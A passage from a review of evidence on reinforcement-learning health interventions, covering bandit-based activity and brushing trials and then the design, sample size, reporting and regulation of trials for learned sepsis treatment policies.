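Unlike REINFORCE, DIAMANTE included a group that received randomly chosen messages. The trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera and colleagues, 2024), recruited people with diabetes and symptoms of depression from public clinics in San Francisco and through online advertisements. One group received text messages chosen by a bandit with Thompson sampling, another received random messages from the same bank, and a control group received only a weekly question about mood. Aguilera and Lyles (2022) explain in their final report to the funder, *Diabetes and Depression Text Messaging Intervention (DIAMANTE)*, that the random group was included to isolate the effect of the algorithm.

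The pandemic disrupted recruitment, and the team enrolled 195 people instead of the planned 276. They analysed 168, leaving out those who never installed the app or had too little usable step data. Phones counted the steps for 24 weeks.

| | Algorithm | Random messages | Weekly mood question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| Estimated daily steps at the start | 3,197 | 3,698 | 3,480 |
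| Change in daily steps for each day of the trial | +3.6 | +0.35 | +0.81 |
| Estimated gain over 168 days | 606 | 59 | 136 |
| Estimated daily steps at the end | 3,803 | 3,757 | 3,616 |

The published gain in daily steps was 19% with the algorithm, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% in the control group. Daily steps grew faster with the algorithm, by 3.26 steps per day compared with random messages (95% interval 1.60 to 4.92) and by 2.80 compared with the control group (1.13 to 4.47).

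At the end of the trial, the algorithm's group walked only an estimated 46 steps a day more than the random group (last row of the table), because it had started about 500 lower. The gap was wider on the first day, when the algorithm's group averaged 2,277 steps and the random group 3,471. The groups differed at the start by chance, so regression to the mean could explain part of the faster growth in the algorithm's group.

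The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The statistical model had a separate starting level for each person but only one trend for each group. Some people increase their walking over six months and others reduce it, and ignoring this treats thousands of days of data from a few dozen people as if the days were independent.

Even if the advantage is real, it might not come from personalisation. The random group received no feedback message on about 20% of days and no motivational message on 24%, compared with 6% and 9% for the algorithm's group. The algorithm's group therefore got about 1.85 messages a day, and the random group 1.56. The algorithm had learned to skip messages less often, which a hospital could copy by sending everyone two messages a day.

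The algorithm's group improved significantly faster than the others in the clinic sample, but not among the 105 people recruited online, who made up most of the trial. The grant report listed HbA1c and depression scores among the planned secondary outcomes, but the 2024 article covers only steps.

### Nudges for 13,463 Fitbit users

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial far larger than any of these. A team mostly at Google, which owns the activity-tracker company Fitbit, randomised 13,463 American Fitbit users to one of four groups for 60 days. Earlier trials of this kind typically had between 13 and 220 participants, according to the paper.

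The control group got no nudges. The other three groups got one app notification a day, in the morning or the afternoon, on one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise. In one group, the theme and time were random. In another, a fixed rule favoured themes related to the barriers each person had reported in a survey at the start. In the third, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time, using the person's characteristics, recent step counts and past reactions to nudges.

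Each day, this bandit had a 0.7 or 0.8 probability of choosing the combination it estimated to be best, and otherwise picked one of the 12 combinations at random. It did not use Thompson sampling. The reward was the change in steps from the person's usual level over the 24 hours after the nudge.

The differences in the table are in daily steps, measured as the change since the month before the trial. The 95% intervals were calculated from the published standard errors.

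| Algorithm compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | +296 (140 to 452) | +210 (46 to 374) |
| Random nudges | +218 (64 to 372) | +147 (−15 to 309) |
| Fixed rule based on the survey | +238 (86 to 390) | +135 (−25 to 295) |

For the first month, this is the best evidence that learning itself changed what people did. All three nudge groups got one message a day from the same bank, so the number and wording of the messages can't explain the gap. The fixed rule, which matched messages to the barriers people reported, did no better than random choice, with a difference of 12 steps in the second month (p = 0.88). Comments from users suggest this was partly because some nudges assumed pavements or stairs that people did not have nearby.

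But the team had chosen the second month as the main endpoint and named four comparisons for it, including the algorithm against random nudges and against the fixed rule. None of the four was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the p-value was 0.195 against both random nudges and the fixed rule. The significant difference in the second month was with the control group, a comparison that was not among the four. In the discussion of the 2025 version, the team reports that the primary outcome was not significant. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted the paper in August 2026. In the new abstract, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) omit the non-significant primary outcome and write that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules".

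The analysis also covers only 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised. They had to average fewer than 8,000 steps a day before the trial and record at least 500 steps on at least seven days of every month. This excluded people who stopped wearing the tracker, and a nudge can affect whether someone keeps wearing it. The analysis kept 55% of the control group and 59% of the algorithm's group. This difference is small, but the measured effect is also small, so the difference could account for some of it.

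About 200 extra steps is roughly two minutes of walking. Lee and colleagues argue that such a gain could matter across a large population if it lasted. The gain shrank between the first month and the second, and the 60-day trial was too short to measure any effect on disease. The control group, which received no prompts, also increased its daily average by roughly 400 steps in the first month, more than the algorithm added.

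The algorithm seems to have learned a fairly simple pattern. Compared with random choice, it sent more nudges about people's ability to exercise and more nudges in the afternoon. Part of the gain may therefore come from finding the best message for the average user. Comparing the algorithm with the most effective single combination of theme and time, sent to everyone, would show how much individual tailoring adds.

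### What a microrandomised trial measures

PEARL randomised each person once to a strategy, whereas a microrandomised trial randomises each person at every decision point to test whether a single prompt has an immediate effect. The best-known example is HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes its first study, in which 37 healthy but sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a 0.30 probability of sending a suggestion.

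Each person went through 210 decision points, about 63 of them with a suggestion, which makes 7,770 in all. The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Written as a formula, the study estimates

$$\text{effect of a suggestion} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_t(1) - Y_t(0)\big]$$

where Y_t(1) is the number of steps a person would take in the half hour after moment t with a suggestion, and Y_t(0) the number without one. Because chance decides, the moments with and without a suggestion are alike on average, and each person serves as their own comparison. This is why so few people can be enough. When the probability changes from moment to moment, as it does under Thompson sampling, researchers use importance sampling with the recorded probabilities.

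An accurate estimate of a suggestion's effect on steps in the next half hour can still be a poor measure of its effect on health. Suppose a suggestion at 12:30 gets someone to take a 1,000-step walk that they would otherwise have taken at 17:00. They take 1,000 more steps in the next half hour, but their total for the day stays the same. Frequent suggestions can also tire people, so that they ignore the app after a month. The study might then find a good average effect per suggestion even though the person ends up no more active. The comparison can also miss a benefit if the app builds a habit of walking at lunchtime, because the person then walks with or without that day's suggestion.

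A microrandomised trial helps researchers build a system by showing which prompts work, at what times and for how long. To find out whether the system improves health, they have to randomise people to have it or not, and follow them. The second HeartSteps study used a bandit to choose when to send walking suggestions over 90 days to people with mildly raised blood pressure. According to the overview by Lee and colleagues, it had a single group, so it could not compare the bandit with a fixed schedule.

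Oralytics has the same limitation so far. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its first phase, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Everyone received an app and an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, about an hour before the person usually brushed, a version of Thompson sampling decided whether to send a prompt. The reward was the quality of the next brushing, adjusted for the estimated effect of a prompt on later brushing, which lets a simple bandit partly account for fatigue.

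With only 140 decisions per person, the algorithm could not learn much about any individual. Trella and colleagues therefore fitted one model to everyone's data and updated it each Sunday. Its decisions could vary with a person's recent brushing and app use, but it assumed that two people in the same state would respond alike. People who use such apps can differ widely. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) lists 12 participants with daily check-in rates from 13% to 82%.

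The system also had practical problems. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants. The team had sent each phone a full schedule of prompts for the remaining days, so that prompts would continue if the connection failed. But the app collected a new schedule only when the person opened it, so people who had lost interest, and who most needed a different approach, kept getting prompts from an old one.

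Every participant in the first phase had the toothbrush, the app and the algorithm, so that phase can estimate how a prompt affects the next brushing but not whether Oralytics improves brushing or reduces cavities compared with usual dental care. Trella and colleagues planned to start a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

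## What a trial would need in order to show benefit to patients

Teams with treatment policies need to test them in a randomised comparison, as the Oralytics team planned to do, though the stakes for patients are higher than in Oralytics. Zhao describes the path from records to routine use as an evidence ladder with six rungs, each depending on the ones below it.

### Six rungs from records to routine use

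| Rung | What the team establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, treatments and reward match the decision doctors face | Whether old records can answer the question |
| Identification | The records contain the recommended treatments and the main reasons doctors chose them | Whether the policy is better than current care |
| Estimation | The policy scores better than doctors and simple rules by several methods | Whether the score depends on the reward, the hospital or hidden confounders |
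| Stress testing | The score holds up when those change | What happens when doctors use the software |
| Prospective study | Patients do better, or no worse, when their doctors have the software | Whether the effect lasts |
| Lifecycle | The effect persists as patients, staff and practice change | How the next version will perform |

Some of the more basic requirements are easy to miss. For example, a hospital record may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient received it. Zhao also warns against expressing an absolute safety rule as a large penalty in the reward, because the algorithm can still break the rule if it gains enough reward elsewhere. The 30-point penalty that Festor and colleagues used removed only a small share of the hazardous sepsis recommendations, whereas blocking those doses outright would remove all of them.

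Zhao recommends testing on different hospitals and later years, since a random split of one dataset hides differences between places and periods. Even that may not be enough, because after a day of treatment under the policy, patients may be unlike those in any hospital's records.

VentPilot so far has only the weaker kinds of evidence. According to Nonalgorithmic, its developers trained the policy on data from 3,002 patients, took account of intensive-care doctors' preferences, and found that the policy scored higher than the doctors' decisions on fitted Q evaluation (FQE). They have not yet reported what happens when doctors use it.

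The ladder is one author's proposal, drawn from a narrative review. It sets no threshold for reaching each rung, so a team could claim the third with an effective sample size of 25. Its main use is to keep readers from mistaking a result on one rung for a result on a higher one, and Zhao suggests that every study state the highest rung it has reached.

The fifth rung has its own stages, from shadow mode to limited use by a few doctors to a controlled trial. The rest of this section is mostly about the controlled trial, using septic shock as the example.

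### Advice that doctors can refuse

Suppose the man with pneumonia is in the trial and chance puts him in the software group. Every hour his doctor sees a recommendation on whether to start vasopressin, and can follow it, change it or ignore it. The treatment under test is the offer of advice. The trial therefore estimates

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{death} \mid \text{doctor has the software}) - P(\text{death} \mid \text{doctor does not})$$

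A trial that compares care with and without the software measures the combined effect of the doctor and the software, which is what a hospital would get if it bought the system. Even a mediocre policy could show a benefit if it made doctors look at their patients more often.

Researchers have to count every patient in the group to which the patient was randomly assigned, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. Doctors refuse advice for reasons, such as when a patient looks worse than the doctor would expect from the measurements. Comparing only the patients whose doctors followed the advice with the control group would therefore bring the bias of a concordance analysis into a randomised trial.

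The software should also run in shadow mode for the control group, so that the team can measure how often the software would have disagreed with the doctors and therefore how much it could have changed treatment. For both groups, the team should record each recommendation, the dose the nurse gave and the time. For the software group, it should also record the reasons for refusals. The algorithm should stay fixed for the whole trial, because otherwise the result would reflect a mixture of versions.

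Death within 90 days is a better main outcome than death in hospital, because a hospital can lower its in-hospital deaths by moving dying patients elsewhere. Doctors will know which group a patient is in, but that knowledge cannot bias the assessment of whether the patient is alive at day 90. Following up survivors to measure disability would cover the other outcome that matters to them.

### How many patients

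For a comparison of two mortality rates, the usual approximate formula for the number of patients in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

Here p₀ is mortality under usual care and p₁ is mortality with the software. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

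If mortality under usual care is 40% and the odds ratio is 0.81, as in OVISS, the odds of death would fall from 0.667 to 0.54 and mortality would fall to 35.1%. To detect that difference with 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level, a trial would need 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.228) / 0.0494², or about 1,500 patients per group and 3,000 in total.

That assumes every patient gets the full benefit. If the advice changes care in only half of the patients who would gain from it, the difference in mortality halves and the trial needs roughly four times as many patients, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

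| Share of the possible gain that patients receive | Mortality with the software | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.1% | 1,500 |
| Three quarters | 36.3% | 2,700 |
| Half | 37.5% | 6,100 |
| A quarter | 38.8% | 24,600 |

The published report on giving vasopressin earlier covered 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals. A trial with 12,200 patients would need about 40 such hospitals over the same period.

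Even the first row is probably optimistic, because its odds ratio comes from comparing agreement and disagreement in old records. The pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a relative risk of 0.95, or a fall from 40% to 38%, which would take about 9,300 patients per group to detect.

The software's advice can leave care unchanged because the doctor refuses it or had already planned the same treatment. The loss from refusals is part of the effect the trial is meant to measure, but patients whose doctors had already planned the same treatment add nothing to the comparison. To exclude them, the team could ask each doctor for a plan first and randomise only the patients for whom the software disagrees. If plan and advice agree in half of all patients, the team would screen about 6,000 and randomise 3,000, instead of randomising 12,200.

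Comparing the doctor's written plan with the software's works for a single decision, such as whether to start vasopressin now. It works badly for doses that change every few hours, because the two plans may agree at noon and differ by evening. Writing down a plan also takes time when the patient is in shock, and may itself change what the doctor does.

The 98.9% acceptance rate in the Shanghai insulin trial does not predict the rate in a septic shock trial, because a policy worth testing in septic shock has to differ from doctors' own choices more often, and doctors are more likely to refuse recommendations they disagree with.

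### Usual care, a fixed rule, or both

A comparison with usual care shows whether a hospital should adopt the software, but not whether reinforcement learning contributed anything, since a reminder to consider vasopressin might have the same effect. Zhao wants policies compared with simple rules and recognised clinical standards as well as observed practice. Trials need these comparisons as much as retrospective scores do.

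A three-group trial would answer both questions by comparing usual care, the learned rule, and a fixed rule, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 µg/kg/min. The fixed rule should appear on the same screen as the learned rule and just as often. Otherwise the learned rule could do better because it prompted doctors more, which may have happened with weekly adjustment in the Canadian insulin trial.

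Comparing the learned rule with the fixed rule takes a much larger trial than comparing it with usual care. Suppose mortality is 40% under usual care, 37% under the fixed rule and 35% under the learned one. Showing that the learned rule beats usual care takes about 1,500 patients per group, but showing that it beats the fixed rule takes about 9,000 per group. If a team can run only two groups, the choice depends on what it wants to show. A hospital deciding whether to buy any system needs the comparison with usual care, while showing that RL found something a simple written rule could not capture requires the comparison with the fixed rule.

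### Patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomising individual patients is the most efficient option, but the same doctors then treat both groups. A doctor who sees the software recommend early vasopressin all week may start it early for a patient in the control group. This effect, called contamination, makes the two groups more alike. If control patients received a quarter of the benefit this way, the trial would need 2,700 patients per group to detect the remaining difference, and it would still understate the software's effect.

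Randomising clinicians would work in a clinic where each patient sees one doctor, but in intensive care a patient may have six doctors in three days, some with the software and some without.

Randomising whole hospitals keeps the groups apart, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes because they share staff, equipment and local habits. A hundred patients from one hospital therefore carry less information than a hundred from a hundred hospitals. The required number grows by a factor known as the design effect:

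$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of patients per hospital, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcome that comes from differences between hospitals. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.02. With 100 patients per hospital, the design effect is 2.98, so each group needs about 4,500 patients from 45 hospitals, instead of 1,500 patients. Recruiting for longer at each hospital reduces the number of hospitals needed, but by less and less. Even with unlimited patients per hospital, the trial would need about 30 hospitals per group (1,500 × 0.02).

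On these figures, randomising hospitals would require fewer patients than randomising individuals only if contamination passed on more than about 40% of the benefit to the control group. The choice also depends on bias, because contamination shifts the result towards no effect, whereas clustering only makes it less precise.

The monthly alternation in VASSPR lets each hospital serve as its own comparison, which removes stable differences between hospitals. This suits a threshold that nurses apply, because they can apply a different one the next month. But software that changes how doctors think about shock may keep influencing them during months when it is turned off.

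### Randomising the same patient more than once

All of these designs test a finished policy. Randomisation can also provide better data for learning one. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial does this by randomising participants again at each stage. The American Statistical Association's *Adaptive treatment designs for optimal medical care* contrasts this with online RL, which aims to give each participant the best treatment while the study is still running.

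Suppose 2,000 patients with septic shock enter such a trial, and researchers randomly assign half to early vasopressin and half to late. Twelve hours later, 400 of the 1,000 patients in the early group are still in shock, and the researchers randomly assign 200 of them to restrictive fluid and 200 to liberal fluid. The other 600 continue as they are. The researchers want to know how everyone would do under the regime "early vasopressin, then restrictive fluid if shock persists".

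Of the 2,000 patients, 800 received care that matched this regime. The 600 who improved had a 1 in 2 chance of matching it, so each counts twice. The 200 who were randomised again had a 1 in 4 chance, so each counts four times. If 150 of the 600 and 100 of the 200 died, the estimated mortality is (2 × 150 + 4 × 100) / 2,000, or 35%.

This is importance sampling with probabilities the researchers set themselves, so unrecorded signs of illness cannot bias it. The effective sample size is about 710, whereas Gottesman and colleagues found 25 matching patients among 3,855.

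The design can handle only a few decisions with a few options each. If doctors chose among the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations at just two points, there would be 625 possible sequences and about three patients for each. The design is also ethical only where doctors consider both options acceptable. That is true of fluid after the first two litres, where the sepsis guideline allows either a liberal or a restrictive approach, but not of withholding vasopressors from a patient in deep shock.

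Unlike a microrandomised trial, this design has only two or three stages, and the outcome here is survival at the end.

The winning regime will tend to look better than it is, as with the best of the AI Clinician's 500 candidates, so it still needs an ordinary trial against usual care.

### Why not test it as an ordinary protocol?

If a nurse could follow a learned rule from a card, a team can test the card instead of the software. Hospitals without electronic records can use a card, and the result doesn't depend on which version of an algorithm was running. The diuretic policy that Lee and colleagues learned is nearly simple enough for this. The trial of early vasopressin tested the simplest reading of OVISS in much the same way and found no benefit.

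Supporters of RL can reply that this leaves out tailoring treatment to the patient, which is the part that matters. Suppose early vasopressin lowers mortality from 40% to 36% in half of patients and raises it to 44% in the other half. Giving it to everyone would leave overall mortality at 40%, while a rule that gave it only to the patients it helps would lower it to 38%.

A rule that sorts patients by the treatment that suits them could lower mortality in principle, but the gain would be very hard to demonstrate. A trial would need about 9,300 patients per group to detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 38%. If the rule sorts only three quarters of patients correctly, mortality falls only to 39%, and the trial would need about 37,500 per group.

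Researchers can check more cheaply whether the learned rule tailors treatment correctly by reanalysing a trial that has already randomised patients to early or late vasopressin. They can calculate what the rule would have recommended for each patient at the start of shock, then see whether early treatment did better than late among patients the rule would have treated early, and worse among the others. Both comparisons are randomised, so confounding by indication does not arise.

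In the example, the effects in the two groups would be 4 points each, in opposite directions. Ignoring clustering, a trial of about 4,000 patients would have roughly a 73% chance of detecting the difference between the groups if the rule sorted patients perfectly, and about a 25% chance if it were right three quarters of the time. So failing to detect the difference in one such trial would not rule it out. But if several trials showed no sign that the rule picked the right patients, a further trial with tens of thousands would be hard to justify.

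It therefore makes sense to test the simple protocol first and use the data from that trial to check whether tailoring appears to work. If it does, a trial comparing the learned rule with the protocol is justified.

### What the team should report

Two guidelines cover how to report these studies. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is for the small early studies in which doctors first use an AI system on real patients. It covers safety, how people work with the system, and any changes the developers make during the study. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. These include which version of the algorithm the researchers used, how it obtained its data, how its output fed into decisions, and what errors it made.

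Incomplete reporting limits how far readers can interpret a result, as with the unnamed algorithm in the Shanghai insulin trial. But a trial can meet every item on a reporting checklist and still have the wrong comparator. Reporting guidelines make such weaknesses visible, but readers still have to judge them.

Zhao proposes an "evidence card" for the stages before a trial. It would state whether the system advises or acts by itself, list every part of the reward and its weight, give the share of decisions that the records don't adequately cover, and describe the policies the team rejected during development. Describing the rejected policies would help show how much of a good score came from trying many setups.

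### The rules in the United States and Europe

In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA explained the limits of this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance it issued on 29 January. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals, or patterns such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
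2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as single laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not issue a specific directive.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA would almost certainly regulate software that uses a learned sepsis policy. The agency holds that doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis of advice when decisions are urgent and critical, and that people are more prone to over-rely on automated suggestions in those situations. It gives no cut-off in hours for what counts as urgent, but its list of regulated software includes a program that alerts staff to sepsis and another that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration.

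By contrast, the FDA's list of exempt programs includes one that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. A program that advises on fluid may therefore be exempt or not, depending on how urgent the decision is and whether the program offers a choice.

In January the FDA relaxed one part of its position by deciding not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). This change does little for software that recommends one of 25 dose combinations, several of which a doctor might reasonably choose.

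The guidance covers which software counts as a device, but not what evidence a regulated device needs. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has put AI on its list of guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, the agency also asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after approval (FDA, 2026), which would matter for treatment policies that use language models.

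In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is normally a class IIa medical device, according to the rule quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy. It moves to class IIb if the decisions it informs could cause serious deterioration, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Vasopressor advice seems to belong in class III.

Most decision-support software also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because an outside body has to assess it under the device rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Makers of this software will have to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight, logging and monitoring. These requirements start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

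The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment that set this date, also lets the European Commission remove AI Act duties that duplicate those in the device rules. It extends to medical devices a provision that lets developers test high-risk AI in real conditions, with safeguards, before it goes on sale. Separately, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on simplifying those rules in December.

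### After launch

A successful trial shows that one version of a policy helped in certain hospitals during certain years. Zhao recommends continuing to monitor the treatments the software suggests, patients' outcomes overall and by group, the advice doctors override, and the quality of the incoming data. If any of these changes substantially, the hospital should review the system, withdraw it or test it again.

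Tracking deaths alone would reveal a problem too slowly. A hospital that treats 300 patients with septic shock a year and has a true mortality of 35% will see between about 30% and 40% in a given year by chance, so the software's entire benefit could disappear without anyone noticing. Shifts in doses, missing data and refusals show up sooner, and pooling deaths across many hospitals gives a more reliable estimate of mortality.

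Using the policy also changes the records that the next version would be trained on. Suppose doctors used to start vasopressin early in half of 1,000 similar patients a year, and with the software they do so in 95%. Only 50 patients a year now start late, down from 500. Those 50 are also less typical, because in each case a doctor had some reason to overrule the advice, perhaps one that isn't in the record. An algorithm retrained on these data would have little evidence against the earlier recommendations.

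Hospitals can avoid this by continuing to randomise a few patients where doctors consider both options acceptable. If a hospital randomised the timing for 100 of the 1,000 patients, about 50 would start late, the same number as with the overrides, and they would be comparable with the 50 who started early. This needs ethical approval, and some patients would not get the option currently thought best for them. The hospital has to weigh that against relying on a policy whose advice it can no longer check.
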